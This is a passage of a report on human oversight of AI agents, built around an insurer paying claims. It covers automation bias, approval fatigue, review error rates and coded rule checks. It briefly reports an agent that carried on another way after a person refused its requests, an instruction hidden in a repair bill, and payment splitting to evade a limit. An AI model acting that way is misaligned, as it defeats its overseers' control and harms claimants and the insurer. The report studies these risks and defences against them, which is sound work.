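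Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time for each decision, so a bank could provide training and a working override button but still expect a loan officer to process 60 files an hour.

Legal scholars have criticised Article 14 for putting so much of the burden on providers. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this neglects how a system's design and the context of its use cause over-reliance. In *AI and Strategic Decisions*, Mozzarelli and Schneider (2026) object that overseers check only the output, and only as far as the manufacturer's design and instructions allow. If the credit model's provider doesn't display the data behind a score, the loan officer can't easily find out that the model used someone else's debts.

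### Automation bias

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested the second effect on 27 radiologists. The radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a particular product.

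In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first judged tissue samples alone and then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assisted assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, correcting their own mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38. Those 38 cases put the rate of automation bias at about 7%, which looks much lower than the mammogram results. But the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. Giving their own answer first may also have made the pathologists harder to sway. Time pressure didn't make these mistakes more common, but it seemed to make them larger.

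Doctors who check AI-drafted messages to patients probably have the task closest to a handler's. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in such drafts.

AI advice can also make reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for people who check debt claims that a court may grant because the defendant never responded. The tool raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per requirement by more than 25%. It cited evidence for its answers, which probably made wrong ones easier to spot. But the experiment only compared people who had the tool with people who didn't, so it doesn't tell an insurer that already has an agent whether adding a person would improve on the agent alone.

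### Are people and AI better together?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) concluded that the vast majority of research contradicts a common government assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm. The paper examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that shared this assumption. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 relied on officials' discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. In practice, police in London thought that a live facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they really were. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. Training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it, and explanations sometimes increased people's trust in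 wrong advice.

Green also argued that oversight rules make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency that doesn't trust an algorithm to decide alone may adopt it anyway because an official will oversee it. Green thinks the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

Even in Green's review, oversight sometimes worked. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (measured as Hedges' g, which allows comparison between different tasks).

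The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One team had used the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, with these results.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
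| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. If so, human approval would be least useful where an insurer has the best reason to delegate, which is when an AI agent decides claims more accurately than the insurer's handlers. Giving those handlers the final say would then probably lower accuracy.

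Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older types of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI and found much the same pattern. Humans working with AI outperformed humans alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

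Results varied widely in both analyses, so neither can be used to predict how a particular team of handlers would do. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task than when both made the whole decision. This finding is exploratory, but an insurer could test it by having the agent read the policy and calculate the sum while a handler judges the photographs.

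### Approving an agent's requests

An agent can ask its user for permission dozens of times an hour, whereas a loan officer may approve one decision per applicant. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to carry out an action but reject 39% of plans.

The 97% figure doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one request. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

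Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was explaining why it had made this check the default. The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check blocked in this experiment. That omission matters because a reviewer who blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. The decline over a long session is still a warning for an insurer whose handlers would each approve well over 100 claims a day.

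Many users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

One possible remedy is to ask people less often. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately. Others set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

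The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but participants who used them blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules. Bounded delegation has the same problem if the insurer's managers also choose "ask" for most of their rules, because referring every unusual claim to a handler only helps if the handler decides well.

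Clearer displays don't always make human checks more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

The agent must also be unable to get around a person's refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, but the agent carried on another way. If a handler refuses a payment, the payment software should block it, however the agent tries to send it, until she changes her mind.

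Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that few researchers have watched people oversee AI in their ordinary work. Experienced claims handlers might do better than volunteers because they know what a normal claim looks like, or they might do worse because they may check less carefully after seeing thousands of normal claims.

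### When does a review add more errors than it removes?

Reviewers approve some wrong decisions and overturn some correct ones. Suppose the insurer's agent decides 20 of the day's 1,000 claims wrongly, and handlers review all 1,000. If they catch 60% of the errors and wrongly overturn 3% of the 980 correct decisions, they fix 12 errors, miss 8 and introduce about 29 new ones. The insurer pays for 50 hours of review and ends the day with about 37 wrong decisions instead of 20.

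Let e be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The review removes errors from a share c × e of all claims and adds errors to a share f × (1 − e). It reduces the total only if

c × e > f × (1 − e).

In the example, the reviewers correct errors in 1.2% of decisions (0.60 × 0.02) but introduce errors in about 2.9% (0.03 × 0.98), so the review adds more errors than it removes. Rearranging the condition shows that review helps only when the agent's error rate exceeds f / (c + f), which for these reviewers is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. At a 2% error rate, they would have to overturn fewer than about 1.2% of correct decisions for the review to help.

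This makes human approval harder to justify as an agent improves. The same handlers would be useful for an agent that gets 10% of claims wrong, because they would fix 60 errors and add 27. The insurer might also not notice when the review stops helping. In the original example, 29 of the about 41 decisions that handlers overturn each day were right, but overturning that many looks like diligent work.

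The condition assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If an error that handlers catch would have done at least two and a half times as much harm as an error they add, reviewing all 1,000 claims reduces the total harm. The insurer could get closer to that ratio by having handlers review only refusals, because wrongly overturning a refusal costs the insurer money, while catching a wrongful one may save a claimant from living under a leaking roof.

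Few experiments report both rates. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests from a simulated agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user says an auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, so a reviewer who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse.

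Volunteers who saw a conventional approval request approved 55% of the unsafe actions and 91.7% of the harmless ones. A second group, who saw the user's original instructions and a statement of the combined effect of the agent's steps, approved only 24.2% of the unsafe actions, but also fewer of the harmless ones (85.8%). Their median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the first group. Volunteers who saw the same facts in a plain log approved 32.5% of the unsafe actions, though the difference between this and the second group's rate could be due to chance.

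With the new display, people caught many more unsafe actions but were also more suspicious of harmless ones. With either the conventional request or the new display, review would reduce the number of mistakes only if at least about 16% of the agent's requests were unsafe. People who rarely see an unsafe request might refuse fewer harmless ones than these volunteers did, but Anthropic's test suggests they might also miss more unsafe ones. An operator may want the review even if it increases the number of mistakes, for example when a missed unsafe request could leak data and a wrong refusal would delay an email by an hour.

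### Referring only some claims

The insurer can meet the condition by sending handlers the claims most likely to have been decided wrongly. Suppose it refers 50 of the 1,000 claims, and these contain 12 of the 20 errors. The handlers catch about 7 of the 12 and wrongly overturn about one of the 38 correct decisions. Nobody reviews the other 950 claims, which contain 8 errors.

| | No review | All 1,000 claims | 50 referred claims |
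|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors that remain | 20 | 8 | 12.8 |
| Errors the review adds | 0 | 29.4 | 1.1 |
| Total wrong decisions | 20 | 37.4 | 13.9 |
| Handlers' time, at three minutes per claim | 0 | 50 hours | 2.5 hours |

Selective referral leaves about 14 wrong decisions and takes a twentieth of the work of a full review. It works because 24% of the referred claims are wrong, which is above the 4.8% at which review begins to help. Even if the handler spent 20 minutes on each referred claim, the work would take only a third of the time of a full review.

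The result depends mostly on how well the insurer chooses the claims. If it picked 50 at random, they would contain one error on average, and the review would slightly increase the total number of errors. The insurer could choose claims by comparing repeated runs of each one, but this would miss the errors that the agent makes every time. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends on both the reviewers' competence and which outputs reach them.

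The table also assumes that handlers judge referred claims as accurately as ordinary ones. Referred claims are probably harder, and a handler who knows that a claim was flagged may be quicker to overturn the software's decision. If handlers caught only 40% of the errors and wrongly overturned 10% of the correct decisions, about 19 wrong decisions would remain, barely fewer than with no review.

The 8 errors outside the referred group are harder to fix, because even a perfect handler would never see them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar problem in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and counted how many jurisdictions could reduce payment errors to a target. If the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 by combining this with ordinary review.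 If the AI flagged all of them, the figures were 21 and 27. The simulation used assumed rather than observed success rates for reviewers, but it shows why an organisation should keep checking some cases that its software does not flag.

### The "moral crumple zone"

A reviewer who can't prevent errors may still take the blame for them. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its errors, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

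Suppose the insurer employs only two handlers to sign off on all 1,000 claims in an eight-hour day. Each has about 58 seconds per claim. If one of them signs off on a wrongful refusal, the file carries that handler's name, although the manager who hired two people instead of seven had far more influence over the outcome.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers. The police chief also blamed them, citing "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use. The case fits Elish's description only in part, because the officers could have investigated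 before making an arrest. But it does show how easily the people who choose a system can blame the person who used it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test that would distribute blame more fairly, in which the system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A handler with 58 seconds per claim usually fails it. The manager who set the agent's limits and the handlers' workload could pass if he knew how often the agent was wrong.

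One real benefit of human approval is that a named reviewer gives the claimant someone to address. The claimant can send the handler a missing photograph or ask her to look again, instead of being passed between the insurer and the company that made the agent. But the handler can provide this without being to blame for the refusal. She needs the authority to reopen the claim, which she could have even if she took no part in the original decision.

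The insurer could therefore name a handler who deals with the claimant and a manager who answers for the agent's error rate and the quality of the review. Lawyers writing for Mondaq about financial firms expect the public and regulators to hold the firm and its senior managers responsible for the AI they choose. Signing the file doesn't solve another problem the lawyers warn about, which is that employees who are remote from an AI's decisions feel less ownership of them and so are less likely to step in when something seems wrong.

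### Measuring oversight and its cost

An organisation can find out whether its human reviewers help. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB proposes that banks ask what risk each human checkpoint should reduce and whether it does. Banks would collect evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems, where they change the outcome and where they only add delay. Pan accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. MongoDB sells software to banks, but the proposal doesn't depend on its products.

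The insurer could measure its handlers' catch rate by planting errors, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. It would need about 92 planted errors to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, which would take 19 working days at five a day. It would need roughly 1,100 correct decisions, or little more than a day's claims, to estimate a false-overturn rate of about 3% to within one point. An independent expert would have to establish which decisions were correct. The insurer must also make sure that no planted refusal reaches a real claimant. Handlers who know about the test may become more alert, so the measured catch rate could be higher than their usual rate.

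Human review can cost more than running the AI. Pan cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's tokens. If a handler costs €40 an hour, reviewing all 1,000 claims costs the insurer €2,000 a day and, in the example above, adds 17 errors. Reviewing only the 50 referred claims costs €100 and removes about 6 errors, or roughly €17 per error. If each review took 20 minutes and the handler caught no more errors, the cost would rise to about €110 per error, which is still small compared with a wrongly refused €1,400 claim.

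Green would require such evidence before a public body could use an algorithm. The body would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the planned human oversight works, and the justification would have to pass a public review. This would be slow, and voting can't establish whether reviewers catch 30% or 60% of errors. But it would put the burden of proof on the organisation that benefits from the algorithm. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

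## Can fixed rules around the model preserve these properties?

The insurer could put a rule check, written in ordinary code, between its AI agent and the payment software. The agent could then only propose a payment, and the code would release it only if it passed the check. Unlike human handlers, who get tired and skim files, the code would apply the same test to every claim. This would give the insurer firm control over which actions the agent can take, but much less over whether the agent has judged a claim correctly.

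### From proposal to payment

Suppose the agent reads a claim for a broken window and concludes that the insurer should pay €480. It can't send the money itself, so it fills in an order with fixed fields for the action, claim number, amount, recipient's account and supporting documents. The code ignores any argument the agent adds in free text and runs checks such as these.

| Check | What the code tests | If the test fails |
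|---|---|---|
| Identity | The order comes from the claims agent and concerns a claim assigned to it | Refuse |
| Permission | This agent may make payments on household claims | Refuse |
| Limits | The amount is at most €500 and fits within the day's remaining total | Refer to a handler |
| Evidence | The file contains a repair bill, and the policy was in force on the date of the damage | Refer to a handler |

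If the code refuses the order, the claim stays open, and the agent can correct the order or pass the claim to a handler.

Several rules may apply to one order and conflict. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system that settles such conflicts with a fixed ranking. If any applicable rule requires refusal, the code refuses the order. Otherwise, it refers the order to a person if any applicable rule requires referral, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the action. It allows everything else. Adding a permission therefore can't cancel a prohibition, and an agent can't get a payment through by leaving out a required document.

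Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the system on 60,000 computer-generated cases, and it never allowed an action that it should have refused or referred. It wrongly allowed an action in 28.7% of cases when they switched off the evidence check, and in 21.2% without the priority for refusals. The test cases followed the same logic as the system, so the results show which parts matter but not how well the system would work in a company.

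The algorithm in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) first logs the decision, then asks for human approval if the rules require it, runs the action, updates the running totals and logs the result. The insurer should also log the version of the rules and the other details an audit trail needs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds a check on where the agent's instruction came from. If a dishonest claimant hid "approve this claim" in a repair bill, the code could refuse the order because it came from a document rather than the insurer's instructions.

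A rule check is only useful if the agent can't bypass it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions did not protect PocketOS because it covered deletions made through the website but not commands from other software. One solution is to put the rules in the database. In *The Third Restructuring of Software Form*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared this with putting them in the application's code, using a factory schedule as the test case. When they left one check out of the code, schedules that exceeded a machine's capacity got through, but a database containing the same rule rejected them regardless of what the application did.

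### What an auditor can re-run

The code's authorisation is deterministic even though the agent's proposals can vary. If the agent processed the window claim three times, it might propose €480, then €455 because it overlooked an item on the bill, then €1,480 because it misread a smudge as a digit. The code would always allow €480 and €455 and refer €1,480.

An auditor can therefore re-run the authorisation years later without the model or the chips it ran on. She needs the order, the facts the code looked up, the date, and the rules and running total at the time. The authorisation meets Bassill's demand for a decision that regulators can re-run and trace to a responsible human, because somebody at the insurer chose the €500 limit and can explain why.

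However, people can't always explain repeatable code. VeriWeave Govern uses a small statistical model to score whether each document is trustworthy enough to count as evidence. The model is frozen, so it always gives the same document the same score. But its scores were poorly calibrated, so they can't be used as probabilities. The insurer could avoid this problem by checking only plain facts, such as whether the file contains a bill from a registered builder.

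The claimant's outcome can also still vary, since the code would allow either €480 or €455. If the policy fixes the sum, ordinary code can calculate it and reject any other amount, but if the sum depends on judgement, the rules only limit how far the agent's answers can differ. A borderline claim might be paid in one run and refused in another, and both decisions could pass the check. If the insurer's rules refer every proposed refusal to a handler, the variation at least can't cause a valid claim to be refused without anyone reading the refusal.

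### Limiting the total loss

The insurer could lower the agent's limit from €2,000 to €500 per claim. A fault that made the agent pay €500 on each of the day's 1,000 claims would still cost €500,000. If the code also enforced a daily limit of €100,000, it would stop the agent after 200 such payments and refer the other 800 claims to handlers. The insurer could then lose at most €100,000 a day through the agent, whatever the model did.

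This is a strong form of predictability because, as long as the limit works, the insurer can know the worst case without knowing how the agent will behave on new claims. But the code must count payments correctly. The algorithm in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* updates its totals after an action has run. If the agent sent ten orders at once, the code might compare all ten with the same old total and allow them all. The insurer can prevent this by having the code reserve each amount before it releases the payment.

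A daily limit also has to leave room for ordinary business. Suppose the agent normally pays 300 claims a day averaging €250, or €75,000 in total. The €100,000 limit covers that, but if a storm doubled the number of valid claims, it would hold back €50,000 that the insurer owes until a handler or manager intervened.

Neither limit ensures that a payment is correct. A claim for €400 of invented damage would pass both. A fault that added €50 to each of the 300 normal payments would raise the day's total only to €90,000, which is below the limit. After 20 days, it would have cost the insurer €300,000. The insurer needs other checks to find such small errors, such as comparing a random sample of payments with the bills.

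### Do rule checks stop violations?

Two research teams tested rule checks on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. In its airline tasks, the booking software carries out any properly formed command, even one the airline's policy forbids. The agent has the policy in its instructions, but nothing else enforces it.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 50 of these tasks and ran each five times. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong although the software had reported no error. The researchers then added four checks in code. One read the booking record before a cancellation and blocked the command if the fare rules didn't allow it. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose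 from 8% to 26%. A repeat with 15 new runs per task found almost the same gain in success rate. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

The checks did not guarantee success. In one task, the agent kept hitting the same block and never found a permitted way to help the customer. The checks also made mistakes. When Reddy and colleagues compared blocked commands with the correct solutions, the cancellation check had been right all 161 times it blocked something, but a check on baggage charges had been right in only 2 of 42 cases. The baggage check was usually wrong despite being just as deterministic, so an insurer has to test its rules as well as its model.

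*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) directly counted policy violations by an agent that used a downloadable model with 26 billion parameters. With the policy only in its instructions, 234 of the agent's 353 commands that changed a booking broke the policy (66.3%). With a rule check, 3 of 116 did (2.6%). Compliant commands fell only from 119 to 113, so the check removed most violations without stopping much legitimate work. In a set of retail tasks, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

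The size of the improvement depends partly on how strictly one reads the policy. The airline's agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. If one confirmation can cover several changes, the agent without a rule check broke the policy in 36.8% of its commands rather than 66.3%. The scores also cover only the parts of the policy that the researchers could turn into code.

### Turning a written policy into code

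Someone has to translate the policy into rules, and Yu and colleagues had a language model do most of this. The model could choose only from a fixed list of conditions that programmers had prepared, and ordinary code then checked each draft rule for faults. Of the 79 drafts for the airline, 29 could not have worked as written. In the retail tasks, the policy required the agent to verify the customer's identity before doing anything else. The draft rule blocked every tool until then, including the tools that look up the customer's identity, so the agent could not have verified anyone.

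Some faults in rules only appear when the rules are applied. A telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by applying the rule to records of earlier conversations, where it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully.

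The insurer could test its own rules in the same way. Before changing a rule, it could run the old and new versions over last year's claims and have a handler examine every case where the results differ. This is much cheaper than re-running the agent, because the code needs only the stored orders and facts. The comparison would also have exposed the problem with the baggage check.

The wording of a rule can determine what happens when a fact is missing. If the database has no policy dates, "Pay only if the policy was in force" blocks the payment, but "Don't pay if the policy had lapsed" allows it, because nothing shows that the policy had lapsed. The insurer must also decide what happens if the check itself crashes. In that case, Reddy and colleagues' software let the agent's command proceed to avoid blocking valid work, but an insurer would probably want to hold the payment.

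### When rules make decisions worse

Some fixed rules block forbidden actions, while others replace a model's judgement. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested the second kind on 600 questions about company and public policies, using a small language model. One variant stored the evidence, policy version and other details for every answer. Its audit records were complete, but only 53.8% of its decisions were right, so complete records are weak evidence that decisions are correct.

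The researchers then added deterministic rules that could override the model. Accuracy rose to 61.2%, but the effect differed greatly between the four task types, which had 150 questions each.

| Task | Model with audit records | With overriding rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |

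The rules changed 401 of the 600 decisions. They corrected 181 wrong ones, made 137 right ones wrong, and replaced 83 wrong ones with other wrong answers. The whole net gain came from the conflict-detection task, where the correct answer to all 150 questions was "needs review". A program that always gave that answer would also have scored 100% on that task. On the other three tasks together, the rules lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%.

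These results come from invented policies, questions the researchers had already used while developing the system, and one expert's answers, so they are weak evidence about how rules would affect an insurer's accuracy. But they fit a sensible division of work, in which rules enforce clear prohibitions and mandatory referrals but don't override the model on questions of degree.

Cautious rules can also send too many cases to people. In a separate test of VeriWeave Govern, Mohsenzadegan and colleagues wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people independently decided whether the proposed action in each scenario should go ahead, go to a reviewer or be refused, and they agreed on every case. VeriWeave Govern matched their decisions in 80.0% of cases, as did two established rule engines, OPA and Cedar, with equivalent rules. Gemma 4, a language model with 31 billion parameters,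 matched them in 97.3%.

All 30 of the rule engines' errors were referrals of actions that both people would have allowed, which is 37.5% of the 80 permissible actions. If the insurer's rules referred payable claims at the same rate, and 800 of its 1,000 daily claims were payable, they would needlessly refer 300 claims. Handlers would spend a total of 15 hours a day reading those claims and would wrongly overturn some of them.

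The language model's better score doesn't show that it could safely replace the rules. Neither the rules nor the model allowed an action that the two people would have stopped, but only 70 of the scenarios contained such an action. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real cases, no failures in 70 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. The rules were also too cautious because the researchers who wrote them were too cautious. Their provisional answers had marked 30 cases for review that the two people would have allowed. Better rules could reduce these referrals without letting the model make the final decision.

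In a simulated care home, residents ended up less lonely when fixed formulas, rather than a language model, controlled social events and home visits. Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, simulated 30 elderly residents over 200 days. In one version, a language model assessed the loneliest residents and fixed formulas used its assessments to adjust events and visits. In another, the model made those adjustments itself. Average loneliness at the end, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.607 with the formulas, 11.7% lower than the 0.687 with the model in control. It was 0.674 under a policy that never changed, slightly better than with the model in control, though that difference could be due to chance.

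The comparison gave the formulas an advantage because they could change each setting only in small steps, while the model could jump between high and low values. Zhong and colleagues think this stability explains part of the result, but they could have imposed the same step limit on the model. The formulas also kept increasing home visits up to the maximum, and the simulation didn't count the cost of visits. A fixed policy with the maximum number of visits from the first day might have done as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The simulation used a small model from 2024 and only four test runs per version, so it gives little reason to expect the same result in a real organisation.

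### Limits written as instructions

The insurer could write its limits into the agent's instructions instead of in code, for example "never pay more than €500 without a handler's approval". This is quicker, and anyone can read the rule. But the model applies the limit through the same calculation that produces the rest of its text, so it may follow the limit in one run and not in another.

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) tested a careful version of this approach in a system that orders stock for supermarkets. Before each important action, the agent had to list the rules that applied, reason about them in writing and choose whether to proceed, change its plan or ask a person. It chose correctly in 38 of 40 runs. One scenario involved a $45,000 order, and the rules required human approval above $10,000. The agent chose correctly in nine of the ten runs of this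 scenario, but in the other it reached the wrong conclusion despite having the correct rules.

With one error in ten runs, the true error rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. A line of code that compared the amount with $10,000 would have been right every time. The agent's written reasoning was complete even when it decided wrongly, so an auditor would have had a full record even though the limit had failed.

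Bandara and colleagues argue that coded rules fail in situations their authors didn't foresee, while a model can apply a rule's purpose to a new case, as a good employee would. Their example is an agent that declined to contact an unregistered supplier. But the rules already allowed agents to contact only registered suppliers, so code could have caught this by looking up the name. The argument is more convincing for a type of damage not listed in the insurer's rules. Code can only refer such a claim to a handler, while a model might recognise that it resembles one the policy covers.

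Instructions and coded checks can work together, since good instructions reduce the number of forbidden proposals and the checks stop the rest. Bandara and colleagues themselves recommend adding a deterministic layer where an organisation needs certainty. More capable models may follow instructions more often, but in Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks with GPT-5.2, the coded checks still blocked at least one command in 43 of 250 runs.

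### Wrong facts

A rule check can work correctly and still release a wrong payment if it receives a wrong fact. Suppose the agent reads a repair bill for €1,480 as €480. The misread amount is under the €500 limit, the file contains a bill and the policy was in force, so the code pays the claimant €1,000 too little. If the agent had read the bill correctly, the claim would have exceeded the limit and gone to a handler.

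The risk is smaller if the code gets its facts from somewhere other than the agent. In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues' check read the booking database instead of trusting the customer, and the agent handled the task correctly in all 16 runs. Without the checks, it succeeded at most once in 16. Yu and colleagues' system accepts facts only from the results of software tools and what the user writes, so the agent can't get a payment through by stating that a handler has approved it.

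These methods suit an airline better than an insurer, because the airline's own database contains nearly everything its rules depend on. The insurer's database contains the policy dates and earlier payments, but the damage appears only in the claimant's form, photographs and bills. The insurer could ask claimants to type in the bill amount, and then refer any claim where this differs from the agent's reading. That would catch the misread €1,480, but not a forged bill.

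Lin and colleagues make the same point about databases. When they had a language model schedule three jobs on three machines, all 20 of its schedules broke the rules, and the database rejected every one. But a database can only check whether a new entry is consistent with its rules and existing entries. It will accept the agent's record of storm damage to a roof that was never damaged if no existing entry contradicts it.

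### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden one

An agent that can't pay €1,400 at once could pay €500, €500 and €400, each of which is within the limit. It might do this without any intention to evade the limit, just by trying a smaller amount after a refusal. The insurer can prevent this by applying the limit to the total paid on each claim. It would then have to consider one person filing several small claims for the same damage, and agents that each handle part of a claim.

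Lin and colleagues argue that permissions for individual tools can never fully prevent such combinations, and that the final check should be in the database, where the effects of all the steps come together. This works for sums and other things the database records, but not when the harm comes from what an outsider learns. Systems such as Cordon can track information across steps, but someone must first specify which information is sensitive and who may receive it.

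Rules can also conflict. Yu and colleagues found that their software accepted two rules that each blocked the tool needed to satisfy the other. Each rule looked sound alone, but the pair would have stopped the agent completely. An insurer with hundreds of rules needs to test them together.

### Judgement

Many policy terms don't translate into code. If a policy covers storm damage only to roofs that have had "reasonable maintenance", the insurer could replace that term with a rule that a builder must have inspected the roof in the past five years. Code could apply this rule identically to every claim, but it would reject a claim from a careful owner who repairs her own roof and accept one for a neglected roof that a builder inspected four years ago. The decisions would be more consistent and easier to audit, but they would no longer follow the policy the insurer sold.

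Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that code can decide from the database and the proposed command, and exclude rules that require legal interpretation or human judgement. For these, the insurer can use code to limit what the agent can do on the basis of its judgement. If the agent concludes that a roof was reasonably maintained, the code could let it pay up to €500. If it concludes that the roof was neglected, the code could send the claim to a handler, who would see the agent's reasons and the photographs before anyone refused it. The agent might still be wrong about the roof, but its mistake alone could not cost the insurer more than €500 on that claim or deprive the claimant of a payment.

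## On what terms do regulators let AI systems act?

The insurer could let its agent pay claims of up to €500, send every proposed refusal to a handler and log each step, but it would still need to know whether its supervisors accept this. Financial regulators generally let firms delegate decisions to AI systems unless a statute reserves the decision to a person. They expect the firm to judge how risky each use is, add human approval where the risk is high, and answer for the result, but they rarely specify what a system may decide alone. Medicines inspectors are stricter in the draft Annex 22, which would keep language models out of critical uses.

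Most of what financial regulators have published about AI agents is advice, which firms can lawfully ignore. But older duties, such as handling claims fairly, apply whether a person or a machine decides.

### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, but it cannot make law. In June 2026 it published a draft called *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a "menu" of 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms.

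One practice concerns human oversight, which the FSB would have firms match to the importance and risk of the use, the system's autonomy and complexity, and how well people can explain its results. It considers oversight effective only if the people involved have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The draft describes six common forms of oversight, which could work as follows at the insurer.

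| Form of oversight | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A handler approves every decision |
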